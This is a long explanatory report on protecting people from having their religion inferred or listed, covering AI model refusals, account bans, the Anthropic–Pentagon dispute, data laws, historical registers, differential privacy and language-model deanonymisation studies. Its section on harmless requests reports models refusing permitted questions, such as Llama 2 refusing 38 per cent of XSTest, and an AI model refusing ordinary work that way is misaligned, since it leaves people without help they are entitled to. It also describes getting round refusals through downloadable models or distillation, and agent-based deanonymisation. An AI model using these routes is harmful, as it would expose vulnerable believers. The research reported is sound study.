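Models have since become harder to push into harmful answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than earlier models on a fixed set of hostile prompts and on a test in which an automated attacker adjusts its approach after each reply. To pass the second test, a model must give no unsafe help in any of the attempts allowed. The fixed set covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, so a good score on it does not show how Astra would respond to a request to sort names by faith.

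The clearest evidence for text is still the low refusal rates that Staab and colleagues recorded in 2023, which are probably out of date. None of the later tests described here measured how often a model declines to guess a person's religion from what they have written.

### Models outside a company's control

Determined users can sometimes get round a refusal, even in recent models. Many would not need to, because they could use a model that its supplier cannot supervise. OpenAI can monitor requests to its own servers and cut off a customer. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot see what people ask, close an account or withdraw the model later, and anyone with a copy can retrain it.

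Simpler programs do not refuse at all. A name classifier like the one for South Asia has no conversation in which it could decline.

A large model can also be used to train a small one, as in the study of ethnicity in individual records. If the large model labels the training examples instead of refusing, the user gets a small model and no longer needs the large one. One reason OpenAI gives for its new rules on training is that a model trained on its outputs can gain capabilities without the safeguards. But the rules ban training models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's own, and a program that only classifies surnames may not count as one. Anthropic requires authorisation to train any AI model on Claude's outputs, which is easier to apply to this case.

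A refusal by the best commercial models still hinders a persecutor. In the 2023 Reddit test, the downloadable models performed well below GPT-4. The gap would matter most for finding people whom a name classifier misses, such as Indian Christians with Hindu names, because identifying them takes careful interpretation of what they write or do. It would shrink as downloadable models improved.

### Account bans

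In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned several accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Its *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user, probably connected to a government entity, who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by people classed as both Uyghur-related and "high-risk", a term the proposal did not define. Another user asked for project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan Facebook, X, TikTok and other sites for extremist speech and ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client.

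Both users asked ChatGPT for help with paperwork, not to work out anyone's religion. Training a model only to refuse questions such as "Is this man a Muslim?" would not have covered these requests. Someone had to look at what the proposal was for to see the problem. Because refusal tests mostly use direct questions, this is a reason to put more weight on monitoring by the company than those tests suggest.

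OpenAI could not confirm what technology the Uyghur proposal would have used, or whether any Chinese government body had used either tool. It described the cases as a limited snapshot that looked like the work of individuals, not of institutions adopting ChatGPT on a large scale. The banned users lost ChatGPT as a writing assistant, but they may have had colleagues, templates and other chatbots to turn to.

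Two other users tried to identify the funders of an X account critical of China and the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not include the names or the funding sources. In these cases the lack of accessible data protected people at least as much as OpenAI's rules did.

A ban by one company does not stop a user from turning to another company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the full report that contained the Chinese cases, says the company was increasingly catching people who used several models. Its example is a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, gives a Chinese influence operator as another example.

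The total number of bans is a poor measure of persecution. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but the figure covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. As with discreet surveillance systems, outsiders cannot know how many users who aimed to persecute people went unnoticed.

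Catching such users also requires the company to examine what customers write and keep some of it. Mireshghallah and Li found in 2025 that Anthropic could keep conversations flagged by its safety software for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven. They add that a court had ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats, including deleted ones, as evidence in a lawsuit. People tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, sometimes including their faith. A government with the power to demand the records a company keeps to catch persecutors could therefore use them for its own purposes.

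### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's refusal matters most when the customer is its own government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) notes that, as a result, federal contracting officers might face restrictions or closer scrutiny when dealing with Anthropic.

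In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

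That argument bears directly on whether refusal can work as a safeguard. A supplier can only decline a use if it keeps some control over the model after selling access to it, and the appeals court treated that control as a danger to the state. The dispute also shows that a company will sometimes accept a heavy commercial cost to hold its position, though not that most would. A government refused by one supplier can look for a more compliant one or run a downloadable model itself.

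Anthropic's limit concerned Americans. OpenAI's principles for national security customers likewise prohibit "mass domestic surveillance", which does not cover foreigners. A data broker with military customers bought location data from the Muslim Pro prayer app when most of the app's users were presumably outside the United States. The companies' general rules against profiling protect people everywhere, but a government contract can change those rules.

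### The 2016 pledge

Technology workers had made a promise of their own ten years earlier. During the 2016 presidential campaign Donald Trump had at times seemed to favour a database of Muslims, and after his victory an adviser to his transition team proposed reviving the registration scheme of 2002. In December nearly 3,000 technology workers signed the Never Again pledge. They promised not to help build databases that would let the US government target people by race, religion or national origin, to oppose any such misuse they discovered at work, and to resign rather than comply. The pledge cited IBM's part in the Holocaust and the internment of Japanese Americans.

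The news site The Intercept asked nine companies whether they would help build a Muslim registry, and only Twitter said no. Within weeks, Facebook, Apple, Google and others also said they would not help. The companies did not have to keep their promise, because the new administration did not ask for a registry. In January 2017 it instead restricted entry to the country by nationality, which required no new database.

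The Dutch evidence suggests that such a pledge might work when the experts who make it are hard to replace. J. L. Lentz was hard to replace, as the occupiers' refusal to let him resign shows, so a few experts could have slowed the central register by refusing to work on it. But Lentz had helped design the system for peaceful ends before the war, so a pledge against building a tool of persecution would not have stopped him then. Making a list by inference also takes far fewer people, so it could go ahead even if thousands of engineers kept their word.

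A pledge may be more useful inside a large organisation, where an engineer who refuses can also warn others. The 2016 signers also promised to press their employers to collect less sensitive data and to destroy dangerous collections. They can keep that promise without having to recognise a persecutor in time.

### The European ban on biometric inference

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their religious or philosophical beliefs, race, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban would cover a program that claimed to tell from a face whether someone was Muslim, even if it was usually wrong. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

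The EU AI Act's ban has an exception for police. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, a help page for customers, describes the exception as covering lawfully acquired data in a context such as authorised law enforcement. The Act also does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A persecuting government would probably describe its search for a minority in those terms.

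The larger gap is that this ban covers only biometric data. A company can infer religion from a surname, a Reddit comment, a shopping history or a phone's location without breaking it. The better tests of inference relied on these kinds of data, while a face is not a reliable guide to belief. Anthropic's clause on religious belief follows the European list almost word for word, and has the same gap unless another of its rules applies.

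Two other bans in the Act cover part of the gap by restricting the use of inferences. One forbids social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or predicted characteristics, if it leads to treatment that is unjustified or unrelated to the original context. A city that guessed residents' religion from their purchases and then denied some of them housing might break this ban. The other forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them. Neither would stop a private company from making a list of probable Muslims and not using it, but European data protection law separately limits the processing of data about religion.

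### Refusing harmless requests

Many people have good reasons to ask about someone's religion, and a model that refuses too readily won't help them. A historian may want to know which families in a burial register were probably Catholic, a novelist may need a plausible Sikh name, and a researcher may be auditing a landlord for discrimination.

Tests of needless refusal use harmless questions that look dangerous. One widely used set, XSTest, includes "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. When researchers published XSTest in 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of the set's harmless questions outright. Developers have improved on that since. OpenAI reported in its *o1 system card* (2024) that its models performed close to perfectly on its standard tests, which count both unsafe answers and needless refusals, and it added harder tests. The company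 found that GPT-6 Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handled harmful ones more safely.

These results weaken the claim that a model can only become safer by becoming less useful. However, they are averages over many subjects, and models could still handle questions about religion worse than questions about software. OpenAI also chose its harder cases because earlier models had handled them badly, so the error rates do not show how often an ordinary user gets a needless refusal.

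Models might also refuse some users more often because of their religion. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave 16 models 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, and measured how often they refused harmless tasks. Some personas raised the refusal rate in some models, but the effect was smaller in more capable models, and the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona. The personas were simulated, so the results might not hold for real Muslim or Jewish users.

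Even a low error rate can produce many needless refusals, just as a fairly accurate program can produce many false names. Suppose a model receives a million questions about somebody's religion, 1,000 of them from people who mean harm. If it refuses 90 per cent of the harmful questions and 2 per cent of the others, it will stop 900 harmful requests and turn away 19,980 harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences are. A historian who is refused may lose only a few minutes, while one of the 900 harmful requests might have exposed a family. But if the people who mean harm could get the same answers from a downloadable model, the refusals would protect nobody and the historian would still have lost the time.

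Developers can reduce the drawbacks of refusal by considering a request's scale and purpose. Anthropic's surveillance rules allow aggregated or anonymised analysis, journalism and consensual tracking, so long as these do not serve a forbidden purpose. OpenAI now scores its models on whether they give a safe answer, which need not be a refusal. If a user asks whether a neighbour called Haddad is Muslim, a model could explain that the name is Arabic for "blacksmith" and that both Christians and Muslims have it, without guessing which the neighbour is. If only one religious community used the name, the same kind of explanation would reveal the neighbour's religion.

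## Evidence on restricting data: not collecting, withholding, deleting and disguising

An AI company can refuse only the people who ask its models, but if data on religion don't exist or stay out of reach, nobody can look them up or feed them to any model. Seltzer and Anderson distinguish five kinds of safeguard for population data. Substantive safeguards leave sensitive items out of the records. Methodological and technological safeguards make the data less exact, for instance by questioning only a sample of people or adding deliberate errors. Organisational safeguards determine who holds which file, legal safeguards forbid certain uses, and ethical safeguards depend on the professional standards of the staff. Governments usually combine several of these, so the evidence is easier to follow when grouped by what officials did with the data.

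### Not collecting

Seltzer and Anderson present the Netherlands as a country that learned from the misuse of its records. They write that the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register shortly after the war, but their source appears to be a single correspondent. Dutch official documents contradict this. *Onkerkelijkheid neemt in 150 jaar gestaag toe* (1999), an article from the Dutch statistical office (CBS), takes its figures on religion up to 1971 from the censuses and reports that the question had not changed since 1849.

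The municipal registers kept their religious denomination column for longer still. In 1946 the government told municipalities to send in the marked cards of Jews for destruction, but clerks seem to have gone on recording everybody's denomination for almost half a century. *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Koşer Kaya and Plasterk, 2015), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the interior minister, dates the column's removal to the making of the law that computerised the registers. That law is from June 1994 (*Wet gemeentelijke basisadministratie persoonsgegevens*, 1994), and the old register rules ended on 1 October that year (CBS, 2007).

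Part of the information survived even then. Dutch churches wanted to keep learning from the town hall when a member moved, so a foundation called SILA now links the register to their membership files. When a church reports a member, SILA has a code, popularly called the "SILA dot", added to that person's register entry. From then on, the register sends SILA the person's new addresses and notice of any marriage or death. Staatsblad's *Besluit van 21 september 1994* (1994), the decree that set this up, required that the code not reveal which church a person belonged to, and counted this condition as met if at least three churches took part.

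The condition protects less than it seems to. Agentschap BPR (2011), then the agency in charge of the system, lists seven participants, all Christian, among them the Protestant and Roman Catholic churches, the Mennonites and the Salvation Army. The dot therefore identifies church members with high precision, and SILA's own file shows which church they belong to. The dot would be very useful to a government hostile to the churches, but its absence would do little to help someone find Muslims. Muslims were about 2.5 per cent of the population in the late 1990s, and if a third of all residents had the dot, Muslims would still be less than 4 per cent of the rest.

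In a motion, Parliament asked the government to end the arrangement, and Plasterk (2016) set out a plan to end it within two years of the motion (*Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*). According to Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group, the next cabinet reversed the decision under pressure from two Christian parties in the coalition. By December 2019, the policy was that existing members could opt out and churches would ask new members for permission (Tweede Kamer, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2019).

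An organisational safeguard weakened in a similar way. Seltzer and Anderson reported in 2001 that the Dutch deliberately kept their population registers decentralised, which would force an invader to deal with every municipality. By 2011 the system also had a central file with a copy of every municipality's entries. Agentschap BPR explained that the file was meant to make it faster and easier to supply data to authorised organisations. This reasoning resembles that of Lentz, who built the wartime central register.

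Dutch statisticians lost little information when they stopped asking everybody about religion. After 1971 they asked only samples of adults, whose answers cannot serve as a list of the population, and they could still publish figures for each province. The wording of the question affected the results more than the sampling did. When interviewers asked people in 1997 which denomination they belonged to, about 60 per cent named one, but only 41 per cent said yes in other surveys that first asked whether they belonged to any church.

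French law went further than Dutch practice. Article 31 of a data protection act of January 1978, as Seltzer and Anderson quote it, forbade storing personal data in computer memory if it related "directly or indirectly" to religious opinions. The word "indirectly" extended the rule to proxies. But from the start the act allowed such data to be stored if the person consented, if a church was keeping a file on its own members, or if the government authorised the file by decree in the public interest. In December 2020 the government widened three police and security files from people's religious activities to their religious beliefs, and a month later the country's highest administrative court refused to suspend the change.

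A 1976 amendment to the United States census law provides that nobody can be compelled to disclose their religious beliefs or membership of a religious body. A voluntary question would still be legal. The Census Bureau asked one in a sample survey of about 35,000 households in 1957, but has kept religion out of the census itself. The rule applies only to the bureau's own questions, so it did not restrict the immigration offices that registered men from mostly Muslim countries in 2002, or the New York police officers who sat in cafés to map Muslim neighbourhoods.

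These three countries show that a state can run its taxes, schools and statistics without a complete list of its residents' religions. The effect of restricting this data depends heavily on exceptions made for sensible reasons, such as forwarding a parishioner's new address.

### Withholding

The 1940 US census asked about race, so the Census Bureau had the data the army wanted after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The law made individual answers confidential. Seltzer and Anderson found that the bureau published its first special report on Japanese Americans two days after the attack, and later supplied the army with tract totals, block maps and a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick. Dedrick and the bureau's director also supported an unsuccessful proposal for a national population register.

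The army did not need a list of names because it could order people to identify themselves. It divided the coast into 108 districts of about 1,000 Japanese Americans each and put up notices ordering everyone of Japanese ancestry there to report. The counts helped officials draw the districts, arrange transport and notice if too few people came. More than 110,000 people lost their homes. The confidentiality law did not prevent this, because the bureau could keep every individual's answers secret and still give the army the counts it needed.

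The bureau denied having released any names, and in 2001 Seltzer and Anderson knew of no definitive evidence that it had. In 2007 they published documents showing that in August 1943 the bureau took about a week to give the Treasury details of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The disclosure was legal because the Second War Powers Act had set aside the confidentiality rule in 1942.

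Withholding names from one office also achieves little if another office has them. Seltzer and Anderson cite the historian Alain Blum, who found that by 1937 Stalin's government apparently relied on other files for names and used the census mainly for totals.

The bureau ran into the same problem after 2001. At the request of customs officials in the new Department of Homeland Security, it prepared tables of people of Arab ancestry, including one by ZIP code and country of origin. The officials said they needed to know which airports should have signs in Arabic. A campaign group obtained the documents in 2004. The figures came from data that anyone could have downloaded, so the bureau had broken no confidentiality law, but the embarrassment led it to require senior approval for such requests. In Seltzer and Anderson's terms, this is an organisational safeguard. It controls help from expert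 staff, which the law had not covered, but it cannot keep back tables that are already public.

In 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, was investigating antisemitism at the University of Pennsylvania. Wiessner (2026), in *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names*, reports that the commission demanded discrimination complaints by Jewish employees, a list of members of Jewish campus groups and the names of staff in the Jewish Studies programme, arguing that it needed to contact people who might have suffered from antisemitism. Penn handed over nearly 900 pages but declined to provide personal information. It also offered to tell its employees about the investigation, which would have let them decide whether to come forward.

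In March 2026 a federal judge, Gerald Pappert, ordered Penn to comply because the demand was directly related to the commission's duty to investigate complaints. Pappert later paused the order while Penn appealed. On 23 July the commission dropped the demand and Penn agreed to end its appeal. The university said it had disclosed none of the contact details. *AAUP gets order over Jewish employee records at Penn ‘off the books’* (Unglesbee, 2026) reports that a national association of professors won its own appeal in October, and the order no longer stands.

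Withholding worked at Penn, but mostly because the university and its professors were willing to go to court. The first judge to rule had treated a list of Jews as ordinary evidence. Barnard College in New York gave way sooner. It supplied its employees' contact details in a similar inquiry, and in April 2025 the commission texted them a survey that asked whether they were Jewish. In the commission's defence, nobody can investigate discrimination against a group without finding out who belongs to it, and there is no evidence that it wanted the names for anything else. But the Dutch registers also had peaceful purposes. The commission can still take other legal action against Penn, and some of the names, such as those of Jewish Studies staff, are presumably on the university's website.

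### Deleting

On the night of 27 March 1943, a group of Dutch resistance members in police uniforms told the guards at Amsterdam's population registry that they had come to search the building for explosives. Two medical students injected the guards with a sedative, and the group carried them into the zoo next door. The attackers emptied the card drawers onto the floor, poured benzene over the cards and set off a series of charges. Somebody had tipped off the fire brigade, which deliberately delayed its arrival and then used as much water as it could to ruin more of the cards.

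The attackers' main aim was to protect forged identity cards. The resistance had become good at making these, and the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen, one of the attack's leaders, ran an operation that produced some 80,000. But a policeman who doubted a card could compare it with the registry's copy, so destroying that copy made the forgery much safer.

The fire completely destroyed about 15 per cent of the records. The figure of 800,000 cards sometimes given for the loss is roughly the population of wartime Amsterdam and more likely describes everything the building held. If the damage was spread evenly, it removed the cards of about 13,000 of the 85,897 Jews whom the city had mapped in 1941. The Germans had already deported many of them, and the central register in The Hague still had entries for the rest. The attack probably saved some Jews who had gone into hiding with false papers, though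 nobody has counted them. Informers betrayed most of the attackers within weeks, and the Germans shot twelve.

British aircraft bombed a building in The Hague on 11 April 1944 to destroy the duplicate identity card records that Lentz's inspectorate kept there. The raid killed about 60 people, most of them office staff. It came more than six months after the last large round-up of Jews in Amsterdam, so it mainly helped members of the resistance and men avoiding forced labour.

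Both attacks came late, and both left other copies in use. Deletion would have been easy and nearly complete in the summer of 1940, when the Jewish community turned down Posthumus's offer, but the danger was not yet obvious. A rule that waits for an emergency before deleting data will usually act too late for the same reason. It is safer to delete data on a fixed schedule, as soon as their ordinary use is over. This can mean losing useful records when no threat appears, and a church that wants to find its baptismal entries in 2080 cannot adopt such a schedule.

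Modern data are easier to delete than paper cards, but also much easier to copy. In 1943 a resistance group could find out which building held the cards. A phone's location history may be held by an app's developer, several brokers and their customers, each of whom may not know about some of the others.

### Legal limits

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, prohibits processing personal data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, among other sensitive traits, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that people have manifestly made public themselves, a religious body's files on its own members, and national laws that serve a substantial public interest.

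In August 2022 the EU's highest court held that Article 9 covers data that can reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, by comparison or deduction. The word "revealing" in the article had left this open. The case concerned an anti-corruption law in Lithuania. The head of a publicly funded body had refused to file a declaration of interests, part of which the authorities would have published online. The declaration would have named the person's spouse or partner, and a reader could infer someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name.

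Two later judgments made this rule stricter. In July 2023, in a case about Facebook, the court ruled that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the information revealed is correct or the company wanted to learn it. In October 2024, in a case about people who ordered medicines online, the court added that the inference needs only a certain degree of probability. These rulings cover imputed religion, so a company that wrongly labels the woman in Munich a Muslim because of her surname is processing sensitive data about her.

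Read literally, though, the rulings cover almost everything. A membership list containing surnames reveals religion with some probability, and so does a supermarket's sales record. No regulator applies Article 9 to every list of names, and when nearly everyone breaks a rule, enforcement depends heavily on whom the regulator chooses to pursue. A European Commission draft leaked in November 2025 would have limited the special protection to data that directly reveal a trait, which would have removed most attribute inference from Article 9. The proposal the Commission published later that month left the definition unchanged but added an exception for sensitive data that remain in the material used to develop or run AI systems despite efforts to remove them.

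Article 9 has had some effect on public bodies. In 2021 a Dutch newspaper revealed that some municipalities had paid a private firm to investigate mosques covertly, although Dutch registers had not recorded religion for a generation. The national data protection authority later fined ten of them €25,000 each. The fines were small and came years after the municipalities had received the reports on the mosques.

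The GDPR does not cover national security, and a separate directive with a looser test governs the police. A persecuting government would act through its security services and police.

The United States has no general law like Article 9, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against brokers of location data under its power to stop unfair business practices. In January 2024 it announced an order against X-Mode, the broker that bought data from the Muslim Pro prayer app, and the company's successor, Outlogic. The order bars them from selling or sharing data about visits to sensitive places, including religious organisations. It also requires them to delete the location data they had already collected, and any products made from those data, unless they obtain consent or make the data harmless. The requirement to delete products matters for AI because a model trained on the data could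 otherwise stay in use after the data were deleted.

In December 2024 the FTC announced a similar order against the broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which sold location data to government agencies. The FTC alleged that Gravy had drawn virtual boundaries around places, identified the phones inside them, and sold lists of people who had attended events connected with places of worship. The order forbids selling, disclosing or using such data, except in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement. It does much more to stop a private stalker or an employer from buying a list of worshippers than to stop the state from getting one.

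These orders bind only the companies they name. A broker that the FTC has not investigated may still sell the same data. If a phone is at one address every Friday lunchtime and at another every night, its location records identify a worshipper's home without any special list.

Seltzer and Anderson judge that confidentiality laws appear to work well in normal times. They warn that in a national crisis legislatures set these laws aside, governments override them by decree or officials ignore them, and that the protection is even more precarious under foreign occupation. Law still helps before a crisis by limiting which files exist when it comes. An occupier who ignores Article 9 will not find data that a company never collected because of it.

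### Disguising

The least disruptive safeguard is to keep the data but make them harmless, and the simplest attempt is to drop the religion field. This leaves proxies for religion in place. An entry in the Dutch register no longer includes a person's religion, but it includes the person's name and the parents' names and birthplaces, which suggest the religion of a family from Turkey or Morocco. Seltzer and Anderson note that in Sri Lanka in 1983, lists generated from voting and tax records apparently guided rioters to Tamil homes and businesses. The South Asian name classifier had no religion field as input either.

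Removing names does not make people anonymous, because other details single them out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites older findings that a postcode, birth date and sex were enough to identify 87 per cent of the US population uniquely, and that four points in place and time singled out 95 per cent of the people in a set of phone records.

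Statisticians can blur such details until each record looks like at least nine others, for example by replacing the birth date with the decade of birth. This is called k-anonymity, here with k equal to ten. It hides which record belongs to whom, but neighbours often share a religion. If all ten men in their forties on a street are Muslims, a soldier with the blurred file learns each man's religion without knowing which record is his.

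Another method is to swap answers between records or change some of them at random. This is harmless in published statistics, but in a file that police might seize, a swap that protects a member puts the outsider who received the member's answer at risk.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is the strictest definition of disguise in general use. It applies to procedures that publish results with random noise added. A procedure is differentially private if adding, removing or changing one person's data cannot make any possible result more than e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection.

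Suppose an office publishes the number of minority members on each block after adding standard Laplace noise with ε equal to 1. The published count will be within 3 of the true one 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a snoop knows everybody else's answers and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular woman belongs to the minority. The published count can raise that estimate to 2.7 per cent at most. This guarantee holds whatever other data the snoop has or later obtains.

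Differential privacy protects religion less well than traits that vary within a household, because families often share a religion. If someone knows that all five members of a household have the same religion, their five answers together can shift the odds by a factor of up to e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, when the privacy parameter is 1 per person. In the worst case, this raises the estimated probability that the household has a particular religion from 1 per cent to 60 per cent.

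The guarantee also leaves small-area counts almost intact. A block with 40 members of the minority will appear to have between about 37 and 43, which is accurate enough for a patrol to use. With ε at 0.1, the noise is ten times larger and the count for a single block becomes unreliable, but a district with 2,000 members still stands out. Neither setting would have given Japanese Americans much protection in 1942. The US Census Bureau used a total ε of 19.61 for the main population tables of the 2020 census. Taken alone, that guarantee is close to meaningless, since e<sup>19.61</sup> is about 330 million, but the bureau spread the total over many tables, and the protection in practice is much better than the worst case.

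Differential privacy does not prevent attribute inference either. It limits what others can learn from including one person's data, but a classifier can infer that person's religion without their data. If a survey finds that 95 per cent of people with a certain surname are Muslims, leaving out any one of them would barely change the result. A company could therefore train a religion classifier with full differential privacy, and the classifier would still label people who had never disclosed their religion.

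When an office adds noise only to what it publishes, it keeps the exact answers, and whoever takes over the office, such as an occupying power, gets them. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, avoids this by adding the noise before the answer reaches the office. In one version, each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

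In the hypothetical country with 100,000 minority members among 10 million people, about 2.55 million people would answer "yes" to belonging, and 75,000 of them would be members. Anyone who seized the forms would have a list of "yes" answers, but only 2.9 per cent of the people on it would be members. The office could still calculate the size of the minority. With no members, about 25 per cent of respondents would say "yes" because of the coins, and each half a percentage point above that corresponds to one percentage point of members. The method works well for statistics, but not for church tax, burial or family law, which require knowing a particular person's religion and are the purposes of most religious registers.

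### Disguising text

Free text is harder to disguise than tables. The Microsoft tool that Staab and colleagues tested in 2023 replaced names and places with asterisks, but GPT-4 could still infer many writers' locations. Some of the same researchers later had one language model infer a writer's traits and then rewrite the text to remove the clues it had used, repeating this several times. This protects writers better than asterisks do, but it removes only the clues that the model detects, and a stronger model may detect others.

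Lermen and colleagues in effect ran a severe test of removing identifiers from text. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for people in technology, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and so to their real names. A language model summarised each user's posts, leaving out names, account handles and web addresses but keeping employers, interests and similar details. The researchers then gave the summary to an AI agent with web search and asked who the person was. It identified 226 of the 338 correctly, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

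The agent was also tested on text that somebody else had tried to anonymise, Anthropic's partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Of 33 who had talked about their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. These figures are less certain because the researchers running the test had to judge the matches themselves.

People who link their real name to an account are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that their profiles are much easier to identify than most. The researchers expect the share of correct matches to be lower for ordinary accounts, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should worsen less, because a well-calibrated system will decline to answer when it finds too little evidence.

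They also tested matching on a larger scale, without web search. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, their system had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When 99 per cent of its matches had to be correct, it found 45 per cent of the accounts, while an older method based on lists of attributes found 0.1 per cent. Performance fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. When 90 per cent of matches had to be correct, the system found 68 per cent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000, and the researchers extrapolate to about 45 per cent among a million.

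None of these tests concerned religion, but they bear on it directly. Someone who has left Islam, or converted to it, may write about this only under a pseudonym. The post already states the belief, so the pseudonym is the writer's only protection. If a forum for a persecuted faith had 1,000 users as easy to identify as those on Hacker News, the agent would name about 670 of them correctly and 74 people wrongly, for at most $4,000. In practice it would identify fewer people correctly, because frightened people reveal less about themselves, but nobody has measured how many fewer. The method would also turn pseudonymous posts into identified records, the kind of data that confidentiality laws were written to protect.

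In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' film discussions into two halves and tried to match them. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3 per cent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Posting less therefore protects people to some extent, though they can do little about posts that others have already copied.

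## Collection, inference or use: the arguments over where to place the safeguard

Since nobody can take back a post that others have copied, some legal scholars think privacy law should pay less attention to which data exist. Some of them would instead regulate the inferences that companies and governments draw from data, while others would base rules on the harm that people do with data of any kind. There is still a strong argument for the older approach of never recording religion.

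### Restricting collection

If a register has no column for religion, an occupier cannot seize that information from it, even one who ignores confidentiality laws and company refusals. Those laws work only if officials obey them, and a refusal works only if the company holds its position.

The French case limits this argument, because the Germans quickly obtained a list of Jews in the Paris region without any official data on religion. But they needed people to come forward to register, and in Belgium many did not. Restricting collection has some value even if it does not stop the persecution, because it makes a persecutor's work slower and less complete.

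It is also hard to say where the restriction should end. Seltzer and Anderson point out that persecutors have sometimes defined their victims as city dwellers, educated people or everyone who could read. A state cannot run schools without recording who attended them. Religion poses a milder version of this problem, since a state can drop the religion column but has to keep people's names, which can reveal their religion.

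### Restricting inference

European law gives people much more control over the data they provide than over what others infer from it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct, delete or object to them. They trace this to the EU's highest court, which had treated data protection law as a check on the data used in a decision and had left the accuracy of the decision to other laws.

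"A Right to Reasonable Inferences", by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposes a right that would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, or that are hard to verify and used for important decisions. Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. The duty would also cover inferences bought from others.

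A bank that wanted to estimate customers' religion from their surnames before deciding on loans might be able to show that its program is accurate, but it would struggle to explain why religion is relevant to repaying a loan. If it went ahead, the woman in Munich could contest both the label "Muslim" and the use of it without having to prove what she believes.

Wachter and Mittelstadt think the law's focus on identifiable people also leaves a gap, because a company can remove the names from its data, build profiles from what remains and apply them to people later. They borrow the example of a supermarket trolley that recommends products based on its contents and how fast it is pushed, without knowing who the shopper is. Similarly, a patrol could stop everybody leaving a mosque without knowing their names.

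The EU court has since narrowed the gap by ruling that the special protection for data on religion covers inferred religion, even when the inference is wrong. Those rulings determine whether an organisation may process the data, but do not require it to justify its method in advance, which Wachter and Mittelstadt propose. The proposed right would still have to be weighed against trade secrets, free expression and the freedom to run a business, all of which European law protects.

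Requiring inferences to be reliable can also harm a minority. The program that classified South Asian names was rarely wrong when it labelled somebody a Muslim, which would make it more useful to a rioter than an inaccurate program. Wachter and Mittelstadt can answer that an inference must be acceptable as well as accurate, so their proposal depends heavily on who judges what is acceptable. They say that organisations should not decide this alone.

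Mühlhoff does not accept accuracy as an excuse. Under Mühlhoff's definition, someone violates a person's "predictive privacy" by predicting personal information about them without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The objection concerns the step from a pattern in a group to a claim about one member, which Mühlhoff calls the prediction gap. Even if smokers get cancer more often than other people, treating Alice as a future cancer patient because she smokes is a bet. Similarly, a survey may correctly find that 95 per cent of people with a certain surname are Muslims, but labelling a particular person Muslim because of that surname is still a bet.

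Mühlhoff also wants the rules to apply earlier, when a company builds a model. European law mostly does not regulate anonymised data, although such data are enough for a company to learn how Likes or purchases relate to religion. According to Mühlhoff, a company may satisfy a request for deletion by anonymising the record. A believer who asked a company to delete her data could then leave behind an example that helps it find other believers. Because one person's data can expose another, Mühlhoff thinks individual consent is too weak a basis for the law, and wants affected groups to be able to exercise rights together.

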